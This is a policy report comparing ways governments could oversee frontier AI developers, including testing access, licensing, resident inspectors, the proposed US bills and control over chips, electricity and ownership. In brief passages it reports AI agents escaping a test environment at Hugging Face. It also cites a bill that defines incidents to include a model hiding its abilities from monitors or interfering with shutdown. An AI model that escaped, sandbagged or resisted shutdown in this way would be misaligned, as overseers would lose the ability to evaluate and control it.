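The US government has struggled to decide who should secure these systems. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA required telephone companies to protect their networks against hackers. In November it cancelled that ruling, which it said had misread the act, and withdrew proposed security rules that it called ineffective (FCC (2025)). Gomez (2025) disagreed in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, arguing that companies had few incentives to fix the weaknesses the Salt Typhoon hackers had used. A government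 that orders a company to build in access should also require it, in the same law, to secure that access.

### Testing access and changes to AI models

An order to install testing access would resemble CALEA. Congress could require every frontier developer to maintain a secure connection through which government testers can run experiments on a model before its release. Industry bodies could write the technical standard, and a regulator could overrule them. One of the developer's employees could open each session. The telephone companies' experience suggests setting a deadline that does not depend on payment and requiring developers to report whether they have met it. CALEA's entire $500 million budget equals a little over two days of Anthropic's sales, so developers would need less financial help than the telephone companies did.

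This would need a new statute, because the FCC could not easily extend CALEA to chatbots as it did to broadband. The act defines an information service as a capability for "generating", "transforming" or "retrieving" information, among other things, over a telecommunications network. That definition fits chatbots well, and chatbots do not replace local telephone service.

Monitoring would be more contentious than record-keeping. A developer could keep records of its own experiments without breaking a promise to anyone, but a government order to search customers' conversations for signs of a planned biological attack might conflict with the confidentiality it had promised businesses. The developer might then withdraw the affected service, as Apple did in Britain. This would be much harder in the United States, where it has its offices and many of its customers.

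An order to alter a model is closer to the FBI's 2016 demand to Apple, because the company's engineers would have to create something it did not want to make. The resemblance is strongest when a government wants safeguards removed, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, and weaker when it wants them added. Apple could say it was defending its customers' security, but a developer that refused to stop its model from helping to make weapons would have a much less popular cause. Developers already train their models to refuse requests for that kind of help, and Anthropic added a new filter to Fable 5 during the export dispute.

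Spies would also target testing access. Test results might include working methods for bypassing a model's safeguards, and a badly designed connection could help someone steal the weights. Testers can do much of their work by sending questions to a model on the developer's computers, which is safer than giving the government a copy.

The comparison with telephones fails in other ways. Police know at once whether a wiretap works because they can hear the call, but testers who find nothing alarming in a model may have asked the wrong questions. CALEA took six years to get from the FBI's requirements to a settled standard for telephone calls. AI developers release new models every few months, so a regulator would have to revise a testing standard continually.

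A wiretap gives police the evidence they want, but testing access would only let the government find out whether a model is dangerous. CALEA expressly gives officials no power to prohibit a new service, so a testing law modelled on it would leave the developer free to release a dangerous model unless another law let the government block it.

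## Licences and resident inspectors in hazardous industries

A licensing law, unlike a testing law modelled on CALEA, lets a regulator stop the release of a dangerous model by withholding permission. The regulator can also attach conditions to a licence, send inspectors to check them, and suspend the licence if they find a breach. Under licensing, delay hurts the company more than the government, because a company waiting for its first licence earns nothing until it proves its case. If the only penalty were a fine, the company could keep selling while officials tried to prove a violation.

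### Nuclear power plants

Running a commercial nuclear reactor in the United States requires a federal licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has issued these licences since 1975. An applicant submits a safety analysis describing the design, the site, possible accidents and the systems meant to contain them. The NRC's engineers question it, outside experts review it, and local opponents can ask for a hearing. The process is expensive. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent more than $500 million preparing one design for approval, and the NRC took 42 months to review it.

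A nuclear reactor licence lasts up to 40 years and contains detailed operating limits. If too many safety pumps are out of service, for example, the operator must repair them within a set time or shut the reactor down, without waiting for an order. A licence for an AI developer could similarly require the developer to pause a training run whenever its monitoring failed.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. They have offices on site, can go almost anywhere without notice, and read the plant's own records of faults. Inspectors may stay at one plant for at most seven years, so that they don't grow too close to its staff.

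In 2024 the NRC had about 2,800 staff and a budget of a little under $1 billion, nearly all of which it recovered from the companies it regulates. Each reactor paid more than $5 million a year, plus about $300 for every hour the staff spent on its applications and inspections. If five frontier developers split the cost of a $1 billion regulator equally, each would pay $200 million a year, less than one day's sales for Anthropic.

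The NRC can also close a plant. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The first of the two reactors restarted about two years later. The owner's fine of $1.25 million was minor compared with two years of lost output.

Regulators hesitate to order closures because they are so expensive. In 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year so that workers could look for cracks. The owner, FirstEnergy, asked for more time, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving a lining less than half an inch thick. The plant had resident inspectors throughout. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had agreed to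 the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the expense. FirstEnergy paid the NRC a record fine of $5.45 million, while the two-year closure cost it about $600 million.

### Examiners inside banks

Banks resemble AI developers more closely than nuclear plants do, because a bank's risks lie in its software and staff decisions and its products change constantly. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which licenses national banks, keeps full-time teams of examiners at the largest ones. In recent years the OCC has had about 3,500 staff and a budget of about $1.2 billion, almost all of it from fees on banks.

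Bank examiners do not approve most new products in advance. They read a bank's internal reports, question its managers, test its risk models and give it a confidential list of problems to fix. If the bank fails to fix them, regulators can issue a public order, fine it, remove executives or restrict its business.

After Wells Fargo employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank in February 2018 from growing beyond about $1.95 trillion in assets until it improved its management. The cap lasted until June 2025, and the bank served its customers throughout. An AI regulator could similarly freeze the computing a developer uses for training while letting it sell its existing models. A freeze would disrupt customers far less than a shutdown, so a government would be more willing to impose it and keep it in place.

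Examiners can still miss serious problems or fail to get them fixed. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on trades run from its London office. The OCC had about 65 examiners at the bank, but the bank had told them little about the trades. At Silicon Valley Bank, examiners knew about many of the problems. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve, in its own review, blamed supervisors for not forcing the bank to act.

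### RAND's comparison of security rules

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) looked for lessons in the security rules of other US industries in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, written for the American research organisation RAND. They describe their sample as seven regimes but list eight, including those for nuclear plants, electricity grids, chemical factories, health records and payment cards. They also conducted 17 interviews with people from government, AI companies and cybersecurity.

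They concluded that a successful regime needs a capable organisation in charge, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and either penalties it can impose or benefits it can withdraw. Regimes weak in any of these had less compliance and more gaps in security. Enforcement also depends on legal authority. When Congress let the chemical rules lapse in July 2023, federal inspectors lost the power to check about 3,200 high-risk sites.

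Mitch and colleagues then designed three regimes for AI developers and compared them with self-regulation.

| Approach | Who must comply | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards, with inspections and power to suspend operations | Every developer of high-risk models | High | High | Heavy |
| Security approval for federal use | Developers that sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Moderate |
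| Certification by an industry body | Developers that join | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | Low | Lightest |

The first option would need a new statute and a new institute in the Commerce Department. The institute would also carry out its own test break-ins to help check how well developers protect their model weights.

The ratings are informed judgements, since no country has tried these regimes on AI developers. According to the study, some features of the older regimes were political compromises and may not be worth copying. The study covers security against theft, misuse and tampering, so a developer could meet every requirement and still train a model that deceives its users. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds much AI safety research, paid for part of the study.

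### Boeing and delegated inspection

A regulator with too few experts may let a company do some of the inspections itself. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before the aircraft can carry passengers, but the agency authorises manufacturers' employees to make many of the checks on its behalf. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, an FAA office with about 45 staff oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who had this authority.

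Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX, which could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Late in development, the company made MCAS about four times as powerful, and key FAA officials did not know. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the Boeing employees doing the FAA's work reported undue pressure. Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a charge that it had deceived the FAA.

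The FAA could have refused to certify the Boeing 737 MAX, and very probably would have demanded changes if it had understood the plane's flight-control software. But it relied on Boeing employees for much of the review, and Boeing wanted the plane approved quickly. AI regulators would also be tempted to delegate, because most people who understand frontier models well work for the developers.

### China's registration system

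China already requires permission for many AI services. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice, this includes most chatbots. The company first tests its own service, and officials can then run their own tests.

A technical standard issued in 2024 listed 31 risks and required a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers had to be acceptable to reviewers. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it was supposed to refuse, and could refuse no more than 5% of those it was supposed to answer.

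By the end of 2024, Chinese regulators had accepted 302 AI services, 238 of them that year, and another 105 applications built on accepted models had gone through a simpler registration. The number of accepted services reached 346 by the end of March 2025. Chinese companies have kept releasing strong models under this system, so requiring prior permission does not necessarily halt an AI industry.

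The system is much weaker evidence that requiring permission prevents catastrophes. Much of the testing concerns political and other prohibited content, and the first category of risk is violating "core socialist values". The rules exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China, so a company can run a dangerous experiment inside a laboratory, or sell a service only abroad, without filing.

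### American proposals for licensing and shutdown

Several proposals would give the US government clearer powers than the ones it used in June. Only some would let officials act before anything goes wrong.

| Proposal | What triggers it | Who acts | Consequences | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Training with more than 10^26 operations | Energy Department | Mandatory testing, and fines of at least $1 million a day | Bill introduced in 2025 |
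| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident involving a model that cost over $100 million in computing | Department of Homeland Security | Restriction or shutdown, and fines of up to $20 million a day | Bill introduced on July 23, 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | The size of the model and developer | Commerce Department and licensed private verifiers | Audits, court orders, and fines of up to $1 million a day for reporting violations | Bill introduced on July 23, 2026 |
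| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | The model's hazard level | Federal examiners inside companies | Required safeguards, and liability for defence AI | Policy outline from November 2026 |

The Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced, comes closest to an ordinary licence because a developer could not deploy a covered model without taking part in the Energy Department's testing programme. Legisletter's *S. 2938* notes that the department would have only 90 days to set up the programme.

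The Kill Switch Act would apply at a later stage. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power to slow or shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), however, the homeland security secretary must first determine that an incident has occurred. An incident can occur without anyone being hurt, such as when a model conceals its abilities from a monitoring system or interferes with an instruction to shut it down.

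The developer would have to carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and confirm that it had complied. Officials would verify this by audit or inspection. The developer could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The developer could also seek review in the D.C. Circuit.

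The July intrusion at Hugging Face might not have triggered this power. The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they escaped. The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". The bill also covers only companies that sell access to the technology and earned at least $500 million from it the year before, so it may not cover a model that is still in the laboratory.

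The maximum fine for defying a shutdown order is $20 million a day, only about 9% of Anthropic's daily sales, but the attorney general could also seek a court order.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does more to detect problems early. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. This resembles a licence, but the statement mainly covers the company's identity, offices, owners and contacts. The penalty for not filing is only $10,000 a day.

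The bill's stronger requirement applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would have access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records, and would examine both the models on sale and those used only internally. At least every six months it would report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit the report first. Developers would also have to report any theft of model weights or loss of control, even if nobody was harmed, which state laws do not require.

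The bill requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry, so they would be more independent than Boeing's employees were. But a developer could still hire the most lenient verifier, as banks could choose among credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The bill partly addresses this by revoking a verifier's licence if models it verified prove inadequately protected, unless it had warned of the problem and recommended adequate fixes.

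*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would use federal examiners instead of private verifiers. Agencies would have six months to publish a hazard scale, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, with safeguards for each level. Examiners based at the developers would have full access to facilities and models during development. The outline does not say whether an examiner could stop a training run or a release, which is a central question for any licensing system.

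Another bill, the American AI Security Act, followed on September 18, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December. Their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January if they have not become law by then.

### Inspectors by invitation

Some developers have given outsiders access without being legally required to. In October 2026 Anthropic said it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access like that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to resident bank examiners. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

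These evaluators may learn as much as a bank examiner would, but they cannot order a developer to fix anything. The developers also chose them and set the terms. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asked for mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). Brundage et al. (2026) had found in January that outsiders could not reliably judge whether developers' claims about safety and security were accurate.

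Britain relies on cooperation too. Its AI Security Institute has tested frontier models for three years, but the institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the country's approach, including the lack of a legal right of access to models and of a "power to stop".

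### Objections to licensing AI

Regulators need a standard for granting licences, but critics point out, and developers admit, that nobody knows how to prove a frontier model safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to document a structured argument for safety before continuing certain training runs, but acknowledges that such arguments will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors.

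There is more agreement on the practices themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that twelve developers' policies all set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and include measures to protect model weights. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found similar overlap among state and international rules, although those rules differ on which models they cover. A regulator could therefore start by requiring good security and monitoring, which it can check, and leave the harder question of whether a model is safe enough until the science improves.

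Nuclear regulators began with incomplete standards too. They licensed commercial reactors in the 1950s but did not adopt general design criteria until 1971. Early licences did not guarantee safety, and regulators had to tighten their rules after a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The FRONTIER Act leaves even more uncertainty because its test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and each verifier can propose its own methods. Two verifiers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

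Slow approval is a more serious problem. A review as long as NuScale's would outlast several generations of models. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months, which would still be far too slow for AI. A one-month delay to a product bringing in 10% of Anthropic's revenue would cost the company about $675 million in sales.

A government could license the developer instead of each model, much as it charters a bank. Nuclear operators can change their plants without prior approval if a written evaluation finds no more than a minimal increase in the risk of an accident. An AI developer could likewise release modest updates freely and seek approval only for a model that crossed a capability threshold. The government's review of GPT-5.6 in June and July suggests a review can be finished in weeks, though outsiders don't know how thorough it was.

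Some critics fear that large companies would use licensing to keep out competitors. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict security rules could favour well-funded firms. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for governments to impose security requirements on developers and on companies that only host or use models. The second group includes many small firms, and compliance would burden them much more.

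High thresholds would avoid most of this harm. The FRONTIER Act's annual audits apply only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. If meeting the bill's requirements cost such a company $50 million over that period, its spending would rise by at most 5%. That could still hurt a struggling challenger, but it would not stop a university or a small start-up.

A regulator can also become too friendly with the companies it oversees, as the NRC did at Davis-Besse. Rasser replies that a form of capture is already possible without a regulator, since Amazon's unverified warning led to the shutdown of a competitor's models in June. He wants a new agency to have safeguards against industry influence and enough money to hire its own experts. Rotating inspectors, as the NRC does, would also help.

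The danger of political abuse is harder to remove, because a regulator that can stop a company's business can make demands unrelated to safety. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously let the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, pursue a claim that New York's financial regulator had pressured insurers to stop doing business with the group. That regulator will soon administer New York's AI law. An independent commission does not fully protect companies from politics either, since Trump dismissed a Nuclear Regulatory Commission member in June 2025 without publicly giving a specific reason.

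A statute can limit such abuse by requiring published licence criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal. Anthropic had none of these protections when it received the export order in June. The Kill Switch Act would provide some of them, but a company could lose weeks of sales before the D.C. Circuit ruled. Letting judges suspend a shutdown within days, unless the government showed an immediate danger, would make the power harder to misuse. It would also give a determined developer more time to resist.

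## Control over chips, electricity, land and ownership

A government without a licensing law for AI may still control a frontier developer's access to the chips, buildings, electricity and investors it needs. Governments already regulate all of these, though mostly for reasons unrelated to AI safety. The United States has much more of this control than any other country because it hosts most of the chips and can restrict where the rest go.

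### Where the chips are and who owns them

About 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. These estimates are from *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, and draw on customs records. *Compute Forecast*, part of the Europe 2031 scenario project, assumes that Europe has roughly 5%.

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. Production is even more concentrated, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

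Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. Epoch AI estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI rent heavily from companies like these, so a government could pressure both developers through a handful of suppliers. The government would have to give every supplier the same order. Epoch AI notes that the leading laboratories leave a lot of AI computing unused, so a developer that lost one supplier could look for another. Google, Meta and xAI would be harder to cut off because they own large numbers of chips.

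In March 2025 the largest AI data centre was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which had 200,000 chips. Its hardware cost $7 billion, and it needed 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 households. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that hardware costs and power needs had both been doubling every year. At that rate, the largest data centre would now contain about $24 billion of hardware and need about 1,000 megawatts, the output of a large nuclear reactor. xAI installed the first half of Colossus in an existing factory in 122 days, but building on an empty site usually takes one to three years. America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or 2% of US GDP, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

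Developers also need a steady supply of new chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so a developer that kept its existing chips but could not get more would soon fall behind. A government could block new purchases to put heavy pressure on a developer without interrupting service to its customers, much as the Federal Reserve pressured Wells Fargo by capping its assets.

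### What export licences can do

BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Under the foreign direct product rule, US export law also covers chips that never enter the United States if they are made with certain American technology, software or equipment, which makers of advanced chips can hardly avoid using. The law can therefore cover a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a data centre in Malaysia. In May, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply advanced chips to a company whose headquarters or parent company is in China, even if the chips stay elsewhere.

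Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries, but a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s would reach the threshold. Colossus had more than 250 times as many chips in 2025. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's work between buildings.

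The rule mostly avoids the question of whether using a computer remotely counts as an export, which made the June order against Anthropic so doubtful. BIS regulates shipments and transfers of chips, which it is clearly allowed to do, and treats remote access as a restricted use of those chips. Its demands on existing data centres are easier to challenge. A data centre that was already serving Chinese companies above the threshold has 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", even if it buys no more chips. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about such arrangements contestable.

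BIS already has experience of attaching security conditions to chips:

- In 2024 it offered foreign data centres a simpler approval process if they passed a review of their customers and security, and if the host government gave assurances that the technology would be safe, as Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported.
- BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the bureau formally rescinded in November 2026, would have restricted chip exports worldwide. Data centres that wanted easier access would have needed strong cybersecurity, secure supply chains and staff vetting, BIS explained.
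- Since January 2026 it has considered applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, provided that an American laboratory tests the chips and the buyer screens its customers, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Applicants must also list remote users from several countries, including China and Russia, under the BIS rule.

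These conditions are meant to keep chips and technology away from adversaries. BIS could also set conditions requiring a developer to protect its model weights or let officials test its models. In 2025, for example, OpenAI announced plans for a large data centre in Abu Dhabi, which needs US licences for its chips. BIS could easily defend a condition about securing weights there, since the theft of a leading model would threaten national security. It could make a similar case for testing how well a model can hack. A condition meant to protect ordinary users from harm would fit the export laws less well.

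The main weakness of export controls is that they don't cover chips a developer uses in the United States. Congress could fill this gap by barring cloud companies from providing more than a set amount of computing to any developer that has not passed an independent security check. The law would also have to cover developers that own their chips, or it would apply to Anthropic but not to Google. Developers might respond by training abroad, so the law would work best alongside similar conditions on chip exports.

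Smuggling is another way around export controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, or about a third of China's total computing capacity. But a well-known American developer could hardly equip a giant data centre with smuggled chips, because its auditors, suppliers and staff would notice. Chinese chips would not be an adequate substitute either. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and one of Huawei's AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest.

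Export controls do more to keep a developer in the United States than to make it safer. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but it exempts qualifying companies with American headquarters if the supplier reports the transaction. A developer that moved its headquarters from San Francisco to Singapore would lose that exemption and need a US licence to equip its new data centres with advanced chips. The Gulf states are trying to attract developers with energy and capital, but the licence requirements also cover them.

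### Federal land, permits and electricity

President Biden came closest to tying data centres to AI safety, with an executive order he signed on January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office. *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) told the Defense and Energy Departments each to look for at least three federal sites that companies could lease for frontier data centres. Construction was to begin by January 2026, and the sites were to run at full capacity by the end of 2027.

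The leases were to contain several safety conditions, as far as the law allowed. Companies would have to follow security standards for everything on the site, including model weights. The owner or operator of each data centre would have to sign an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute to facilitate research and testing on any model developed, stored or run there. Companies would also have to disclose their investors and exclude any that the Defense or Energy Department considered a security risk.

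These conditions covered security and testing, but they did not let the government block a dangerous model. A developer could also avoid them by building on private land. A data centre's operator is often not the company that trains the models, so the operator would have had to write the testing duty into its contracts with developers.

President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, and replaced it with one intended to speed up permits for data centres, as the National Law Review reported. No data centre had opened under Biden's terms. If companies had signed leases, the safety conditions would have been harder to remove, since a contract remains in force after the order that led to it is revoked. But the Trump administration could still have declined to enforce them.

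In March 2025 the Institute for Progress (2025), a Washington think tank, proposed a more generous bargain. The government would create "Special Compute Zones" for clusters of at least 5,000 megawatts, where companies would get faster permits and help financing power plants. In return, they would have to defend their technology against the best state-backed hackers. The institute argued that a developer that spends enough on security today risks falling behind rivals that do not, so the government should reward security. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, likewise argue that Washington should treat the security of leading laboratories as its own responsibility.

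The subsidy could be worth a lot to a company short of power. If a new data centre would earn $10 billion a year, opening it six months early would bring in up to $5 billion more, which would pay for very expensive security. The subsidy would be worth much less to a developer that already had enough electricity, and it would give the government no control over models trained outside the zones. It would probably not drive developers abroad, since a company that disliked the conditions could build elsewhere in the United States.

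Most data centres are on private land, where state and local officials issue the important permits. They decide where a company may build, how much it may pollute and, with the local utility, when it can connect to the grid. They can delay a project for years, but usually only over issues such as noise, air quality or the cost to other electricity customers. An official who refused a pollution permit because a developer had not tested its model would probably lose in court. Since 1987 the Supreme Court has also required governments that demand property in return for a building permit to show that the demand is connected to the harm the building would do. A developer might cite those rulings to resist a demand for access to its models.

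A state legislature could write an AI safety condition into its electricity law. Texas already requires large new users, including data centres, to install equipment that lets the grid operator cut their power in an emergency. The operator is allowed to do this to prevent a blackout, but not to stop a dangerous training run. Cutting the power would also be a crude response to a safety problem, because a cloud company may serve many customers from the same building.

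Developers can also generate their own electricity or go to another state. xAI ran Colossus partly on gas turbines while it waited for more grid power. Residents complained that it was operating turbines without a permit, and local officials approved 15 of them in July 2025. For Colossus 2, xAI put turbines across the state line in Mississippi. A single state that imposed costly safety conditions might lose the next data centre without making the developer any safer. Federal conditions would be harder to avoid, because the developer would have to leave the country and, for many of the most likely destinations, apply for licences to take advanced chips there.

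### Foreign investors and the golden share

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American companies and some smaller foreign investments in them. It can demand changes to a deal, and the president can block one that threatens national security. These powers come from a permanent part of the Defense Production Act, so they would remain in force if the act's temporary powers lapsed in December.

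In January 2025 President Biden blocked the Japanese company Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel. President Trump reopened the case and allowed the purchase that June. The White House's *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation* keeps the prohibition in place unless the companies sign a national security agreement and comply with it. The agreement gave the government a "golden share", which carries a veto over certain decisions. Cooley, Carone and Liu (2025), in *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*, thought this was the first time the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) had required a perpetual golden share.

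| Subject | Terms of the golden share |
|---|---|
| Financial rights | One preferred share, which pays no dividends and which the government cannot transfer |
| Board | The government appoints one independent director and can remove that director |
| Moves abroad | U.S. Steel needs consent to move its legal seat out of the country, or to transfer production or jobs abroad |
| Headquarters and name | It needs consent to leave Pittsburgh or change its name |
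| Investment | It needs consent to cut the roughly $11 billion that Nippon promised to invest by 2028 |
| Acquisitions | It needs consent for major purchases of competing American businesses |
| Plant closures | It needs consent to close, idle or sell its Granite City plant before June 18, 2027, or other plants before June 18, 2035, with exceptions such as temporary idling |

*Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) lists most of these terms, and S&P Global (2025) took the closure dates from the company's filings. While Trump is president, he or someone he chooses must give written consent. At other times, the Treasury and Commerce Departments decide. The charter voids any action taken without the required consent, according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’*.

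By September 2025, Trump had used these powers to stop a planned shutdown at Granite City, according to *Trump is already wielding his 'golden share' authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025). In November, he appointed one Commerce Department official to exercise his veto and another to sit on the board, in his *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (Trump, 2025).

A similar share in a frontier developer could require the government's consent before the company sent model weights abroad, moved its headquarters or released a model that had failed a safety test. This would restrict a move much more than OpenAI's agreement with California, which only requires notice. The government's director could also read the company's internal test results. The terms would need careful drafting. U.S. Steel's mills are hard to replace, but a developer could leave its old data centres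 running in Tennessee and put all its new ones in Abu Dhabi, which a ban on transferring existing production might not cover.

Getting a developer to issue such a share would be the hard part. U.S. Steel accepted one because it wanted a foreign buyer and the president could stop the sale. CFIUS can review only foreign investments, so Cooley and colleagues overstate its power when they warn that it could now "effectively nationalize any U.S. business with a conceivable nexus" to national or economic security. It generally cannot review a small stake that gives the investor no control, board seat, special access to technology or say in important decisions. Anthropic went public without selling itself to a foreign company. OpenAI, which has had trouble completing a funding round, might be more exposed if a Gulf state's fund offered money in return for a board seat.

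The government could instead buy shares. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it had already promised, but it got no board seat. A 10% stake in Anthropic would cost about $175 billion at the company's value after its first day of trading, and the government would have little control because Anthropic's founders and its trust would still outvote it. Congress could try to force developers to issue golden shares, but the developers would probably argue that Congress had taken their property and owed them compensation.

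A president could abuse a golden share for political ends, just as he or she could abuse a licence, and the terms of the U.S. Steel golden share do not require a published test before a veto. If the government also owned ordinary shares, it would have a financial interest in the success of the developer it was supposed to restrain.

### What countries with few chips can do

A country such as France or Britain could put safety conditions on data centres within its borders. But unlike the United States, it would usually host only a small part of a developer's computing, and the developer could build its next data centre in a country with cheaper power and fewer conditions. The host government would have more influence over a data centre already running, because the owner could not easily move it. But if the conditions applied only to models trained on the site, a developer could train its models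 in the United States and use the site to handle customers' requests.

Ownership rules are also less useful to a country where no leading developer has its headquarters. Britain has a golden share in the defence company BAE Systems, and France has one in Thales. A French golden share in Mistral might keep that company in France, but it would not affect OpenAI. The European Court of Justice has struck down several golden shares because they restricted the free movement of capital without good enough reason, so France would have to show that its veto was necessary for a purpose such as public security.

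Taiwan and the Netherlands have few AI data centres but control companies that the whole industry needs. If the Dutch government stopped ASML from exporting lithography machines, TSMC could still make chips with the machines it has, and the chip shortage would eventually hurt every developer, including the careful ones. Taiwan could act faster by restricting TSMC's exports. But it would have trouble targeting one developer, because TSMC sells mainly to chip designers like Nvidia, and Taiwan would be reluctant to confront the United States, which it relies on for defence.

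Washington can also use other countries' dependence on American chips to impose its own conditions abroad. Under the 2024 approval scheme, it asked host governments for assurances about security, and under a future version it could ask them to require testing as well. A Gulf state that wanted 100,000 chips might well agree. A developer that moved there to escape American safety rules would then face similar ones, for as long as the host country needed new chips and Washington was willing to withhold them.

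## Whether regulated firms move: economic models and measurements

A developer would move abroad only if a country's safety rules were very costly and moving would let it escape them. Economists have modeled this choice and measured how factories, banks, start-ups and scientists responded when governments changed rules or taxes. They have no comparable measurements for frontier AI developers.

### When leaving pays

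A firm that cares only about money leaves when

*C* > *M* + *L*

*C* is the compliance cost the firm would avoid by leaving, and *M* is the one-off cost of moving. *L* is what the firm would lose after moving through missed sales and worse or more expensive inputs, such as staff and electricity. All three must cover the same period.

Suppose a hypothetical developer would spend $1 billion a year for five years complying with safety rules, and consider first the case where the rules apply to any model trained in the country. Moving its data centres and staff abroad would cost $8 billion, and more expensive electricity and losing some researchers would cost another $2 billion. The developer stays, because leaving would cost $10 billion in total and save $5 billion.

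The calculation is different for the developer's next data centre because it has not paid for that one yet. Building it abroad would add only $500 million in set-up costs and $1.5 billion in higher input costs, and would move enough training abroad to save $3 billion, so the developer builds it there.

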